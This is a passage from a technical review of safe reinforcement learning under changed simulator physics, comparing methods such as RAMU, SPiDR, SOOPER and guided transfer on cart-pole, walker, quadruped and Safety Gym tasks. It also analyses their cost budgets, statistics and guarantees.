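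The main comparison uses six tasks from the Suite, with five training runs per method. In two of them, a cart-pole has to swing up its pole without turning it too fast near the top, and the experimenters change either the pole's mass or the slider's damping. Two others limit a walker's joint velocity and change the length of its torso or thigh. The cart-pole's threshold is 0.115, which is presumably the share of steps that may violate the limit, or 115 steps in an episode of 1,000.

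Some methods optimize for the worst-case cost, some for the worst-case reward, and some for both. A baseline satisfies the constraint during training but does not account for changed physics. Comparing them can show whether making the reward robust is enough to keep a policy within its constraint, or whether the cost must be made robust separately.

Mankowitz and colleagues measure the overshoot,

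$$\psi = \max(0,\; C - \beta)$$

where $C$ is the policy's cost and $\beta$ the threshold. If the experimenter computes the overshoot in each altered simulator before averaging, a safe setting can't cancel out an unsafe one. For example, costs of 0.05 and 0.18 have an average of 0.115, which just meets the cart-pole's threshold, but the average overshoot is 0.0325.

Mankowitz and colleagues report that their robust methods consistently did better than the baselines across the six tasks. Low overshoot alone would not show this, because a cart that leaves its pole hanging also has no overshoot. A worst-case method can become that cautious if its uncertainty set is wide. They therefore also report the reward and a penalized reward that accounts for both reward and overshoot.

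### Five tasks with one changed parameter each

Queeney and Benosman tested their method RAMU, which gives extra weight to unfavourable dynamics, on five tasks from the Suite. They changed one parameter per machine.

| Task | Constraint | Changed parameter | Default | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | cart position | pole length | 1.0 | 0.75–1.25 |
| Walker walk, walker run | joint velocity | torso length | 0.3 | 0.1–0.5 |
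| Quadruped walk, quadruped run | joint angle | torso density | 1,000 | 500–1,500 |

Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the budget allows violations in up to 100 of them. Queeney and Benosman trained every method five times on each task, for a million steps each time. They then ran each policy for ten episodes in each altered simulator.

RAMU was compared with ordinary safe reinforcement learning, which trains only in the nominal simulator, two versions of domain randomization, and adversarial training. One version of domain randomization varies the same parameter as the test, over the middle half of the test range. The other varies a different parameter (the pole's mass, or the friction under the walking machines). In adversarial training, a second policy takes control 5% of the time and picks actions that raise the cost.

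The table gives the share of policies within budget across all tasks and altered simulators. Reward and cost are relative to ordinary safe reinforcement learning.

| Method | Within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe RL | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization, same parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
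| Domain randomization, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

The 51% could arise if training pushes a policy's cost up to its budget at the default setting and the cost rises steadily with the parameter. The policy would then stay within budget below the default and exceed it above. Because the test ranges are centred on the default, about half the settings would be safe.

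Domain randomization helped substantially only when it varied the parameter that later changed. For example, a policy trained on poles of different weights does barely better on longer poles than a policy trained on a single pole. With RAMU, the designer doesn't have to guess which parameter will change, because the method rescales every observed movement at random. The version of RAMU that uses a plain average instead of a risk measure reached 74%, so most of the gain over ordinary training came from the random rescaling, and the risk measure added the last six points.

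The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence. Each method has 25 trained policies, so if each task has the same number of settings, one policy that passes in every altered simulator instead of none adds four percentage points. RAMU and the better version of domain randomization differ by only that much. The gap between RAMU and ordinary training is equivalent to about seven policies, which is less likely to be due to chance. Results also varied by task, which the averages don't show. Adversarial training produced robustly safe policies for the quadruped, while RAMU was safer on the other three tasks.

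Testing only ten episodes per setting leaves some doubt about whether each policy is correctly labeled safe or unsafe. If a policy's true average cost is 95 and the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 30, the ten-episode average has a standard error of 9.5. The policy then has about a 30% chance of averaging above 100 and being labeled unsafe.

Averaging costs relative to ordinary training can be misleading. Suppose ordinary training has costs of 10 and 300 in two altered simulators, and a new method has costs of 20 and 90. The new method's relative costs are 2.0 and 0.3, which average 1.15, so it looks worse than ordinary training even though it removed the only budget violation. Reporting the share of policies within budget avoids this problem but ignores how far the others exceed it.

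Queeney and Benosman also chose the strictness of each constraint. They tried safety coefficients from 0.15 to 0.30 and used the strictest at which ordinary safe training achieved as much reward as unconstrained training, or came closest to doing so. Satisfying the constraint therefore reduces reward only slightly in the nominal simulator. This makes RAMU's higher reward less surprising, and that advantage may not carry over to tasks where the constraint conflicts with the goal.

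### Changes that training left out

In their simulated tests of SPiDR, As and colleagues focused on the harder case, in which the test changes something that training never varied. They used RaceCar, the PointGoal2 task from Safety Gym and four machines from the Real-World RL Suite, and trained each method five times.

| Task | Varied in training | New in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | motor gear | pole length |
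| Walker walk | motor gear | torso length |
| Quadruped run | gear for lifting and extending the legs | torso density, friction, yaw gear |
| Humanoid walk | hip gear | friction, knee gear |
| PointGoal2 | motor gear | mass, damping |
| RaceCar | parameters of a simple car model | tyre forces, detailed motor dynamics |

In RaceCar, the test simulator uses different equations of motion from the training model, so the mismatch is a model-form error. The training model treats the car as a bicycle and leaves out tyre forces.

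SPiDR stayed within budget on all six tasks. Policies from nominal training and from plain domain randomization exceeded it, apparently on every task. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four machines from the Suite, but on RaceCar only SPiDR satisfied the constraint. This may be because RAMU only rescales movements that it observes, so a component of the state that doesn't change in training doesn't change in RAMU's alternative next states either. For example, RAMU would not add a sideways slide that the training model can't produce.

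The result for domain randomization is consistent with what Queeney and Benosman found when they varied the wrong parameter. To check whether more variety would fix the problem, As and colleagues also widened the range of the car's throttle parameter in RaceCar in four steps, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. Policies trained with plain domain randomization still violated the constraint. A wider throttle range produces faster and slower cars, but all of them grip the road in the same idealized way.

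On a cart-pole balancing task, As and colleagues tested a stricter form of constraint. Their algorithm tracks the total cost during an episode and penalizes the reward once that total exceeds the budget. This is meant to keep each episode within budget with high probability, rather than only the average across episodes. Without a penalty for disagreement among simulators, the policy still went over budget in the altered simulator. A large enough penalty kept it within budget and reduced the reward slightly.

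SPiDR's success is harder to explain than the failures. Its penalty grows with the disagreement $v$ among the training simulators, and on the cart-pole these differ only in gear. If the force is the gear $k$ times the command $a$, then

$$v(s,a) \;\propto\; a^2\,\operatorname{Var}(k)$$

in any given state. A command at 30% of full strength has 9% of the penalty for a full-strength command, and a zero command has none. The map of $v$ that As and colleagues computed for the cart-pole fits this, since disagreement generally rises with the size of the command. But the penalty contains no information about pole length, which is what the test changes.

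SPiDR's policy therefore probably worked with other poles because the penalty trained it to push less hard. The same may be true of the walker and PointGoal2, where training also varies only the motors. A useful control experiment would replace the extra simulators with a penalty proportional to $a^2$, added to the cost. If that worked as well as SPiDR, the benefit would come from gentle control in general. If SPiDR did better, the disagreement between simulators would be making the policy cautious in the right states.

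As and colleagues also varied the number of simulators that SPiDR compares at each step from 1 to 128 on three walking tasks. With eight or more, the policies stayed within budget on all three tasks, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly. With only one, there is no disagreement to measure, so SPiDR reduces to plain domain randomization. They also trained a cart-pole policy on small greyscale images, computing the penalty from the true simulator state, and this policy satisfied the constraint too.

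SPiDR's theory requires the penalty to be at least as large as the gap between simulated and real cost. When both were measured, this held on all six tasks, although only barely for the humanoid. The check needs the test simulator, so a designer can't run it before deployment. The cart-pole experiment on the weight $\lambda$ has the same limitation. A weight of 0.6 kept the policy safe for every gear range tested, but it was found by looking at costs in the test simulator, so the result shows only that a good weight exists.

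The size of some changes is also uncertain. The printed table lists changes of −0.75 to +0.75 to the walker's torso length, but Queeney and Benosman give the default length as 0.3, so the largest reductions would make it negative, which is impossible. Either the software interprets the numbers differently or the table contains an error, so it is unclear how hard the walker test was.

### A policy that estimates which machine it controls

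Han and Feng compared their method with SPiDR and three other baselines in May 2026. They trained in 2,048 simulators and tested in 64 new ones with ten random seeds each, on PointGoal2 and a driving task. Their policy is a borderline case for this kind of test because, although its network weights are frozen, it uses data collected on the new machine to update its estimate of how that machine behaves.

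The policy also becomes less cautious as the estimate improves. For each action, a network predicts the whole distribution of future cost. The policy ignores the lowest-cost fraction $\eta$ of outcomes, where $\eta$ is the risk level, and averages the rest. If the predicted cost is spread evenly between 0 and 16, the average is 8 at $\eta = 0$, 10 at $\eta = 0.25$ and 12 at $\eta = 0.5$. With a budget of 10, the policy accepts the action at the two lower risk levels, but at $\eta = 0.5$ it adjusts the action in small steps to lower the predicted cost.

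Han and Feng calibrate this schedule offline by measuring in simulation how fast the estimate improves with data. In PointGoal2, $\eta$ fell as data accumulated but levelled off at about 0.25. Without the schedule, the policy started with no extra caution, and its cost exceeded the budget at first and then fell. A robot could do real damage in that early period, even if its long-run average cost were acceptable.

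On PointGoal2, with a budget of 10, they report the following averages.

| Method | Training reward | Training cost | Test reward | Test cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng | 35.17 | 9.46 | 49.59 | 8.86 |
| Nominal training | 92.98 | 9.70 | 91.43 | 29.62 |
| Domain randomization | 61.20 | 9.63 | 83.17 | 35.92 |
| SPiDR | 35.45 | 9.95 | 43.44 | 11.20 |
| Adversarial observations | 30.20 | 9.76 | 12.90 | 24.07 |

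The method in the last row trains the policy while an adversary distorts its observations. It had a lower reward than all the others and still went far over budget.

The nominal policy's reward fell by less than 2%, while its cost tripled. The policy trained with domain randomization earned a third more reward, but its cost nearly quadrupled. An experimenter who recorded only reward would have concluded that this second policy performed better under the changed physics.

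Domain randomization failed in Han and Feng's test even though it varied the same parameters as the test, over partly overlapping ranges. In Queeney and Benosman's experiment, varying the right parameter helped considerably. One difference is that Han and Feng change mass, damping and gear together, and their largest changes are far outside the training ranges. Varying the right parameters during training seems to help, but not enough to rely on when several change at once.

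The driving task, with a budget of 20, separates the methods less clearly. Han and Feng's policy and SPiDR stayed within budget, with test costs of 16.80 and 18.53. Domain randomization was slightly over, at 21.58, and had the highest reward. Nominal training had a cost of 30.98 and adversarial observations 27.80. The policy trained on adversarial observations had a training cost of 21.03, also over budget, although Han and Feng write that all methods met the constraint in training.

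Han and Feng's safety theorem does not cover these tests, because it assumes that the real machine falls within the training distribution, and the brakes in the driving test are weaker than any in training. The calibration also comes from training machines, and for simplicity it uses median values instead of cautious ones, so its estimates may be less accurate for a car with much weaker brakes. The low costs are therefore evidence that the method works beyond its assumptions, at least on these two tasks.

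### Is SPiDR too cautious?

Han and Feng object that, under wide training ranges, SPiDR's penalty may even lead the agent to stop completely to avoid cost. This is plausible if the designer keeps a weight $\lambda$ that suited narrow ranges, because the penalty grows much faster than the range.

As and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for most of their tasks. They report that SPiDR's reward was competitive with the best achievable in the test simulator for the walker, quadruped, humanoid and race car. However, that list does not include PointGoal2, the only task that both papers use.

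Han and Feng's table only partly supports their criticism that SPiDR is too cautious. In training on PointGoal2, SPiDR earned slightly more reward than their own method (35.45 versus 35.17). In the test, their method earned more (49.59 versus 43.44), but SPiDR was also 12% over budget, which does not suggest excessive caution. On the driving task, both policies reduced the speed variations of the car ahead to 47%, although SPiDR earned less reward overall.

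SPiDR was cautious in the wrong places. It uses the same policy for every robot, so it has to slow down for heavy robots even when it is controlling a light one. Han and Feng prove a simple version of this limit. Suppose two machines need different actions in the same state, and the wrong action loses at least $\delta$ in reward. If a policy that sees only the current state picks the first action with probability $p$, it loses at least $(1-p)\delta$ on one machine and $p\delta$ on the other. It therefore loses at least $\delta/2$ on one of them, however much data it trains on. A policy that can tell the machines apart can avoid this loss.

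Several features of the comparison limit what it shows about SPiDR. Han and Feng built all the methods on a shared learning algorithm, which is fair but differs from the one that As and colleagues used. They report only one SPiDR score per task, whereas changing $\lambda$ would give a range of results with lower costs and lower rewards. It is also unclear whether the reported training cost of 9.95 includes the penalty. SPiDR's budget applies to cost plus penalty, and a penalty large enough to reduce the reward should leave the ordinary cost well below 10. The 9.95 therefore probably includes the penalty, in which case the policy's actual training cost was lower.

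The reward differences may also be noise. On the driving task, the test rewards are $364.85 \pm 160.74$ for Han and Feng and $279.88 \pm 200.05$ for SPiDR. The difference of 85 is about one standard error if the ± values are standard deviations across ten seeds, but about eight if they are standard deviations across all 640 runs. The costs on PointGoal2 have smaller spreads, so the ranking of the two safest methods there is somewhat more certain.

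### Tracing a failure to its cause

The main advantage of freezing the policy is that an experimenter can tell which change caused a failure. In Queeney and Benosman's tests, only one parameter differs from its default, so if the quadruped commits more violations at high density, the density must be the cause. The comparison is more precise if the experimenter uses the same starting positions and random numbers before and after the change.

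When several parameters change together, a failure has no single obvious cause. As and colleagues change the quadruped's density, friction and yaw gear in the same test. An experimenter could return each parameter to its default in turn and check whether the policy becomes safe again. If restoring either friction or density alone makes it safe, the two changes are dangerous only in combination.

Testing one parameter at a time misses such combinations. A full grid finds them but grows quickly. With six parameters and ten values for each, varying one parameter at a time takes 60 settings, while a full grid takes a million. Running each grid setting for ten episodes of 1,000 steps takes 10 billion steps in total, which may still be feasible. At the training speed that As and colleagues report, 200 million steps in under an hour on one graphics card, the grid would take about 50 hours.

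Another weakness is that the designers of a method also choose its tests. SPiDR stayed within budget on its own version of PointGoal2, where the robot is at most 5% heavier than normal, but went over budget on Han and Feng's version, where the robot can weigh twice as much as normal. With the motor at its default strength, the worst-case coasting distance is 2.9 times the nominal one in SPiDR's test and 4.1 to 22 times in Han and Feng's. Both groups may have chosen their ranges fairly, but designers naturally test the problem their method is meant to solve. A third party could set the ranges before anyone trains a policy.

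Averages over altered simulators can also hide failures. Han and Feng report that average cost stayed below the budget at all three levels of changed physics. But an average of 8.86 over 64 simulators could mean a cost of 5 in 48 of them and about 20, twice the budget, in the other 16. Each simulator represents a robot that someone might own, and low costs on other robots don't make an unsafe one safer for its owner. Reporting the highest cost, or the share of simulators over budget, would reveal such failures without any new runs.

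### What a clean record allows

Even a test with no failures at all leaves room for a substantial failure rate. Suppose each episode has the same unknown probability $p$ of a violation, and the experimenter sees none in $n$ independent episodes. The chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the highest $p$ still compatible with the result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

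With 128 episodes, the limit is 2.3%, so a robot that ran 100 episodes a day could average two violations a day and still have a reasonable chance of passing the test.

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 640 | 0.47% |

The right $n$ depends on the claim. Running 16 episodes in each of eight randomly drawn simulators gives 128 episodes, but only eight samples for estimating the share of simulators in which the policy is unsafe. The limit on that share is therefore 31%, and running more episodes in the same eight simulators would not lower it.

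When a claim is about a training method, each training run counts as one trial. Most of the experiments above use five runs per task. Even if all five policies are safe, the method could still produce an unsafe policy up to 45% of the time on that task. Success on several tasks makes such a high rate less plausible, but different tasks are not repeated trials of the same experiment. A designer who plans to deploy one particular policy can avoid this uncertainty about the method by testing that policy thoroughly.

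The calculation also assumes that the simulators' physical parameters follow the same distribution as those of the real machines. If the ranges are wrong, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the error they cause.

### Searching for the smallest change that breaks a policy

Instead of running a policy on a fixed grid, an experimenter can search for the smallest change that takes it over budget. With $p_0$ for the default parameters and $\delta$ for the change, the problem is

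$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_{p_0+\delta}(\pi) > d.$$

The experimenter has to put different parameters on a common scale, for instance by dividing each change by the largest one that seems plausible.

When only one parameter changes and the safety cost rises steadily with it, repeated halving can find the value at which a policy becomes unsafe. Suppose a policy is within its cost budget at a pole length of 1.0 and over it at 1.25. The experimenter tests 1.125, keeps the half that contains the switch from safe to unsafe, and repeats. Five tests locate the switch to within 0.008, whereas a grid with that spacing would need 31.

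With several parameters, the search can try random changes, keep the smallest ones that cause or nearly cause a violation, and sample new changes near those. It needs only the total safety cost of each run, not the simulator's equations. It can also find combinations that single-parameter tests miss. Suppose six parameters contribute equally to the cost, and the policy exceeds its cost budget when their scaled changes add up to more than 1. A parameter changed alone must then change by more than 1 to cause a violation, but if all six change together, each needs to change by only slightly more than 1/6.

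A grid gives the share of settings that are unsafe, which depends on the range chosen. A search instead finds how far the parameters can change before a policy becomes unsafe, so an experimenter could report that one policy tolerates an 8% loss of friction and another 30%. This distance does not depend on where a range ends, but it does depend on how the experimenter scaled the parameters.

Random variation can mislead a search for failures, because the search favours settings where the policy had an unlucky run. The experimenter should repeat the worst settings with fresh episodes before calling them failures. A search that finds no failures does not prove that a policy is safe, since a small dangerous region may lie between the settings it tried. The search may also return settings that describe a robot nobody could build, such as a heavy one with an almost weightless torso, unless the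 experimenter excludes such combinations beforehand.

When the result is realistic, the designer can use it to decide what to measure. If a policy exceeds its safety limit once friction falls by 8%, and friction varies by 15% across the floors where the robot will work, the designer has reason to retrain the policy before deployment.

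## Simulated tests in which learning continues after the physics change

A robot that keeps learning after deployment can adapt to friction or weight that its designer estimated wrongly, but the mistakes it makes while learning happen on real hardware. To study this, an experimenter trains an agent in one simulator, then lets it continue learning in an altered simulator that represents the real robot. Every safety violation in the second simulator counts, including those in the first episode.

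*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) used an early form of this design. Its agent learned what was unsafe in one set of environments, then used that knowledge to restrict its actions while it learned new tasks. In tests on navigation, four-legged walking and handling objects, the agent had substantially fewer accidents, such as falls and dropped objects, than earlier methods. More recent methods give the agent a complete cautious policy that can take over when the learning policy leads it into danger.

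### When SOOPER hands over control

SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues, starts with a cautious policy trained in advance. In their simulated tests, they trained this policy with SPiDR. A second policy starts as a copy of the first and keeps learning on the new machine. SOOPER also trains several neural networks to predict the machine's next state, using every transition recorded there so far. It treats a prediction as uncertain where the networks disagree.

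At each step the learning policy proposes an action $a_t$, and SOOPER allows it only if

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{\tau}c_{\tau} \;+\; \gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t) \;<\; d$$

The sum is the discounted cost so far. $Q$ is a pessimistic forecast of the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action and the cautious policy chooses every action after that. The forecast adds a penalty $\lambda\sigma$ at each predicted step, where $\sigma$ is the disagreement among the networks and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. If the total reaches the budget $d$, the cautious policy takes over until the episode ends.

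Suppose the budget is 10, the discount factor is 0.99, and a cart has a discounted cost of 4 after 50 steps. The learning policy proposes a hard push. The networks forecast a cost of 6 and an uncertainty penalty of 3, so $Q$ is 9 and the total is

$$4 + 0.99^{50}\times 9 = 9.45.$$

The cart makes the push and incurs a cost of 0. On the next step, the policy proposes another push with a forecast cost of 7 and a penalty of 4. The total is now $4 + 0.99^{51}\times 11 = 10.59$, so the cautious policy takes over.

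The handover should still keep the cart within budget, because the previous check's figure of 9.45 already included the cost of letting the cautious policy drive from the next state onwards. After more episodes, the networks' predictions for the second push may differ less. If its penalty falls from 4 to 1, the total becomes 8.79 and SOOPER allows the push. The agent can therefore try more actions under the same budget as it collects data.

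The learning policy trains mostly on episodes that the networks generate. These episodes end wherever a handover would occur, and the final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from there. If a plan earns 20 before a handover and the cautious policy would add 30, the plan is worth 50, and the learner should prefer one that earns 60 without a handover. The learner also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which improves the networks. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, costs stayed high on the cart-pole and race car tasks. With the early endings, handovers became rarer over training.

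### The guarantee and its main assumption

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within budget in every episode of learning. The main assumption is that the cautious policy is already safe under every plausible version of the dynamics, that is,

$$C_f(\hat\pi) \le d \quad \text{for all } f \in \mathcal{F}_0,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the cautious policy and $\mathcal{F}_0$ contains all dynamics within a stated distance of the simulator. The real machine must belong to $\mathcal{F}_0$, so SOOPER needs the same coverage assumption as the worst-case methods. The networks' uncertainty estimates must also be accurate enough to contain the true dynamics, and new data can improve those estimates only if the set was right to begin with.

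The proof also requires a very large uncertainty penalty. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and costs of at most 1, the formula for $\lambda$ is

$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}$$

if the model's scale constant is also at most 1. Here $n$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ sets the width of the confidence range and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the size of the machine's random noise. Four state variables, $\beta = 2$ and noise of 0.1 give a $\lambda$ of 5,940. The penalty would then use up a budget of 10 by itself unless the average uncertainty were below about 0.00002, which is tiny next to noise of 0.1. The cautious policy would control almost every episode from the start.

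In practice, Wendl and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a tunable setting. In their cart-pole test, larger values kept the agent within budget more consistently but earned less reward. The experiments therefore test whether the handover rule works with a moderate penalty and approximate uncertainty estimates, which the theorem does not establish.

A second theorem bounds the total reward lost while learning, compared with the best safe policy. Over $N$ episodes, the loss is at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. Because $\Gamma$ grows with $N$, the bound on the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about $N^{1/7}$. Such slow growth is a reasonable assumption for smooth dynamics, but less so for a robot whose feet keep striking the ground.

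### Five tasks with a change of simulator

Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies under shifted physics and then continued learning under the true physics. For RaceCar, the two simulators use different equations of motion. For the other tasks, the table gives the cautious policy's training ranges as changes from the default.

| Task | Constraint | Training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | cart position | pole length ±0.1, gear ±1 |
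| Walker walk | joint velocity | torso length ±0.1, gear ±5 |
| Humanoid walk | joint angle | friction ±0.05, hip gear ±20 or ±60 |
| PointGoal | hazards and vases | driving gear ±0.2, turning gear ±0.1 |
| RaceCar | impact energy, leaving the arena | simpler equations |

These ranges are modest, since a change of 0.1 in pole length matches the easiest level in the Real-World RL Suite. It is also unclear how unfamiliar the second simulator was to the cautious policy. The paper's appendix gives pole length as an example of a parameter not observed during training, but its table lists pole length among the parameters randomized in training. If the true pole length was between 0.9 and 1.1, the policy may have trained on poles of about that length.

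The three main baselines all start from the same cautious policy as SOOPER. SAILR also switches to a backup policy, but does so when a proposed action looks worse than the backup's choice. CRPO lowers cost when the policy is over its cost budget and raises reward otherwise. Primal-Dual adjusts a penalty on cost during training. CRPO and Primal-Dual do not guarantee safety during learning, but Wendl and colleagues include them because practitioners would normally use such methods to fine-tune a policy from a simulator.

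The SOOPER experiments used five random seeds per method and estimated cost and reward from batches of 128 episodes. The safety measure was the largest cost recorded at any point in learning. SOOPER stayed within budget on all five tasks. On each task, its improvement over the cautious policy roughly matched or exceeded that of every baseline that also stayed within budget.

The largest recorded cost is a stricter measure than the cost rate that Ray and colleagues used, which averages over the whole training run. Suppose an agent has a cost of 5 in each of 190 episodes and 60 in each of another ten. The average is 7.75, within a budget of 10, despite the dangerous period. The maximum would reveal that period if the experimenter tested the policy during it.

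Each recorded cost is an average over 128 episodes, so it can hide rare disasters. The figures also come from runs with SOOPER's handover rule switched on, so they don't show that the learned policy is safe by itself. A designer would therefore have to keep the cautious policy and the cost forecast running after training ends.

Wendl and colleagues also added SOOPER's handover rule to CRPO. With the rule, CRPO also learned safely, but more slowly than SOOPER and with less reward. The rule therefore seems to provide most of the safety, while the way SOOPER trains its learning policy accounts for much of the improvement in reward. SOOPER also stayed within budget on a cart-pole task with greyscale image observations after pretraining under different physics.

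### Cautious policies of different strength

A designer who doesn't know how large the sim-to-real gap is may make the cautious policy more cautious than necessary. To test whether this slows or prevents learning, Wendl and colleagues trained three policies for PointGoal2, each cautious enough to cover a different gap. The policies started with different rewards, but SOOPER stayed within budget and reached near-optimal reward with all three.

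This is encouraging for designers because it suggests that too much initial caution reduces performance only temporarily. Unlike a fixed policy, SOOPER can drive the robot slowly at first, in case it is heavy, and speed up once the data show that it stops quickly.

But all three policies were safe on the new machine, so the experiment varies how much spare budget they had and does not test a policy that starts over budget. A designer can also choose a safe backup from which the agent learns little. In a PointGoal1 test with a smaller goal instead of changed physics, SAILR used a simple braking rule as its backup. It stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER, which could fall back on a policy already able to reach goals.

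### A guide that learns without a goal

*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) uses a different kind of starting policy. It adapts a method from *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), in which an agent called the guide learns to move safely before anyone gives it a task. A new agent, the student, then learns the task with the guide's help. Earlier guarantees for this kind of transfer assumed that the physics relevant to safety stayed the same, but in the 2025 study the physics changes when the student starts.

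The guide learns in a source environment with costs but no task reward. Standing still would satisfy the constraint, so the guide receives a bonus for covering distance. Zubia and colleagues prepare it for different physics by disturbing its actions during training, either with random noise or with an adversary that tries to raise the cost. A third method rewards the guide for behaving less predictably.

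In the target environment, the student acts until the first unsafe step of an episode, and then the guide takes over for the rest of it. This rule is simpler than SOOPER's because it needs no forecast, but it cannot prevent the first violation. Training also rewards the student for imitating the guide whenever the student's cost is too high.

In three pairs of environments built with Safety-Gymnasium, a small robot drives among obstacles. The first pair has one fixed hazard, the second has five hazards that move between epochs, and the third has eight hazards and eight vases. The target version in each pair adds a goal and changes the robot's mass and friction. Zubia and colleagues used eight multipliers from 0.5 to 1.5 for each parameter, which gives 64 combinations.

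They first tested the finished guides across all 64 combinations, without a student. The table shows selected results for random action noise, with the worst cost before the slash and the average after it.

| Weight of action noise | One hazard | Five hazards | Hazards and vases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 805 / 317 | 863 / 269 | 537 / 89 |
| 0.12 | 874 / 438 | 843 / 179 | 90 / 34 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 / 0.2 | 91 / 22 | 286 / 127 |
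| 0.29 | 3.2 / 0.1 | 96 / 18 | 859 / 168 |
| Budget | 5 | 8 | 25 |

Across both kinds of action disturbance, 27 of 36 guides had a lower worst-case cost than the undisturbed guide in the same environment. But only two guides, both in the single-hazard environment, stayed within budget in every combination. Zubia and colleagues warn that they trained only one batch of guides, so the table can't show which amount of noise is best. A second guide in the single-hazard environment was listed with zero weight on unpredictability, so it was presumably also undisturbed, but its worst-case cost was 147, compared with 805 for the first. Chance alone may therefore produce very large differences between guides.

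### A safe guide can leave a student unsafe

Zubia and colleagues then measured the safety jump-start, the relative difference in first-epoch cost between a student with a guide and one that learns from scratch. A value of −80% means the guided student incurred 80% less cost, and −100% means the transfer was fully safe.

The guide trained with noise of 0.29 had a cost of at most 3.2 in the one-hazard environment when it drove alone. With a student that chooses actions at random from a learned distribution, the guide's worst jump-start was +195%, or almost three times the cost of learning from scratch. The average jump-start over all combinations was −19%. With this type of student, every guide had a positive jump-start in its least favourable physics.

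One likely reason is that the student gives up control only after something has gone wrong. By then, a heavy robot on a slippery floor may be sliding fast into a hazard. A guide that always avoids hazards has little practice at leaving them, so it may perform well alone but still handle situations created by another policy badly. A test of a fixed policy would miss this problem because no student puts the guide in those situations.

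The percentages exaggerate some failures, though, when the student learning from scratch has a low cost. If that cost is 20 and a guided student's is 59, the jump-start is also +195%, while a rise from 400 to 459 is only 15%. Picking the worst of 64 noisy measurements also tends to select unlucky runs. The results depend on the learning algorithm too. Students that added noise to a deterministic policy mostly had lower costs with a guide, even in the worst physics. The same guide's worst jump-start with such a student was −63%.

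For a full training run, Zubia and colleagues chose the five-hazard environment and physics that looked hardest for the average guide, with 1.5 times the default mass and half the friction. If friction here acts as damping proportional to speed, the robot coasts about six times as far as normal when its motor cuts out at top speed. The student whose guide had trained under noise of 0.29 was safe almost from the start, with a jump-start close to −100%, and began with a much higher reward than the student whose guide had trained without disturbances.

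This run shows that a fully safe transfer is possible even under a large change in physics, but it is probably not the worst case for this guide. For the same environment, the tables list a worst jump-start of −56% with a deterministic student and +86% with a random one, so the guide seems to have done worse in some combination that looked easier on average.

Zubia and colleagues prove that if a guide is safe under all sufficiently similar physics in the source environment, it is also safe under the possible physics of the target. This does not remove the concern, because the theorem gives no way to calculate the required range of physics and applies only when the guide controls the robot alone. The student controls the robot until the first violation, and the theorem does not limit what state the robot is in by then.

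### Physics that change every episode

SOOPER's agent and the students in Zubia and colleagues' study each face one new machine that stays the same, but in the Suite's 2020 training experiments the physics changed every episode, on either the uniform or the cyclic schedule. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* reports that wider parameter ranges slowed learning in every task, for both D4PG and a second standard algorithm, DMPO.

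Learning slows on the cart-pole because an update that helps in one episode can hurt in the next. For example, a push that works for a long pole may be too weak to catch a short one. The agent has to learn a compromise or infer the current pole's length from its movement. These experiments measure reward but not constraint violations, so they can't show whether changing the physics also makes learning more dangerous.

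SOOPER might struggle with such changes, because its theory assumes a single set of true dynamics and its networks pool data from all earlier episodes. After many episodes with short poles, the networks might make nearly identical but wrong forecasts for the long pole now on the cart. The uncertainty penalty would then be small, so SOOPER could allow a push that uses too much track. Running SOOPER on the Suite's cyclic schedule would test this. If costs rose after each repair, the agent would need to discard old data or detect that the machine had changed.

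### Cost readings, resets and the first policy

Letting the agent learn on the new machine reveals harm that a frozen policy would never cause, but these experiments need conditions that are easier to meet in simulation, including a reliable cost signal. SOOPER adds up past costs to decide when to hand over control, and in practice it also learns to predict costs from the same readings. If a sensor misses one unsafe step in five at random, an agent that appears to use its whole budget of 10 has an actual cost of 12.5. In Zubia and colleagues' method, if the sensor misses the student's first violation, the student stays in control.

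Simulation also resets a robot after a fall or crash, so it starts the next episode undamaged and in a normal position. With a real robot, somebody has to pick it up and repair it, and damage from small impacts can accumulate. An agent that always stays within a budget of 10 unsafe steps per episode can still take 2,000 over 200 episodes. Resets also matter to SOOPER's guarantee, which requires the cautious policy to be safe from the usual starting positions. A robot that has to continue from where it crashed may not meet that condition. Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets as an unsolved problem.

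The agent also needs a safe policy to begin with, and testing in the original simulator can't confirm that it has one. SPiDR's policy went over budget in Han and Feng's version of PointGoal2. If SOOPER started with that policy, an accurate forecast would often trigger a handover to it almost immediately, even though it exceeds the budget. The agent would also collect little data from its own actions, which could make it hard to learn a safer policy. An experimenter could measure how serious this problem is by starting SOOPER with cautious policies that are 5%, 10% and 20% over budget and recording whether the cost falls.

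## Tests on physical robots and the effects that changed parameters miss

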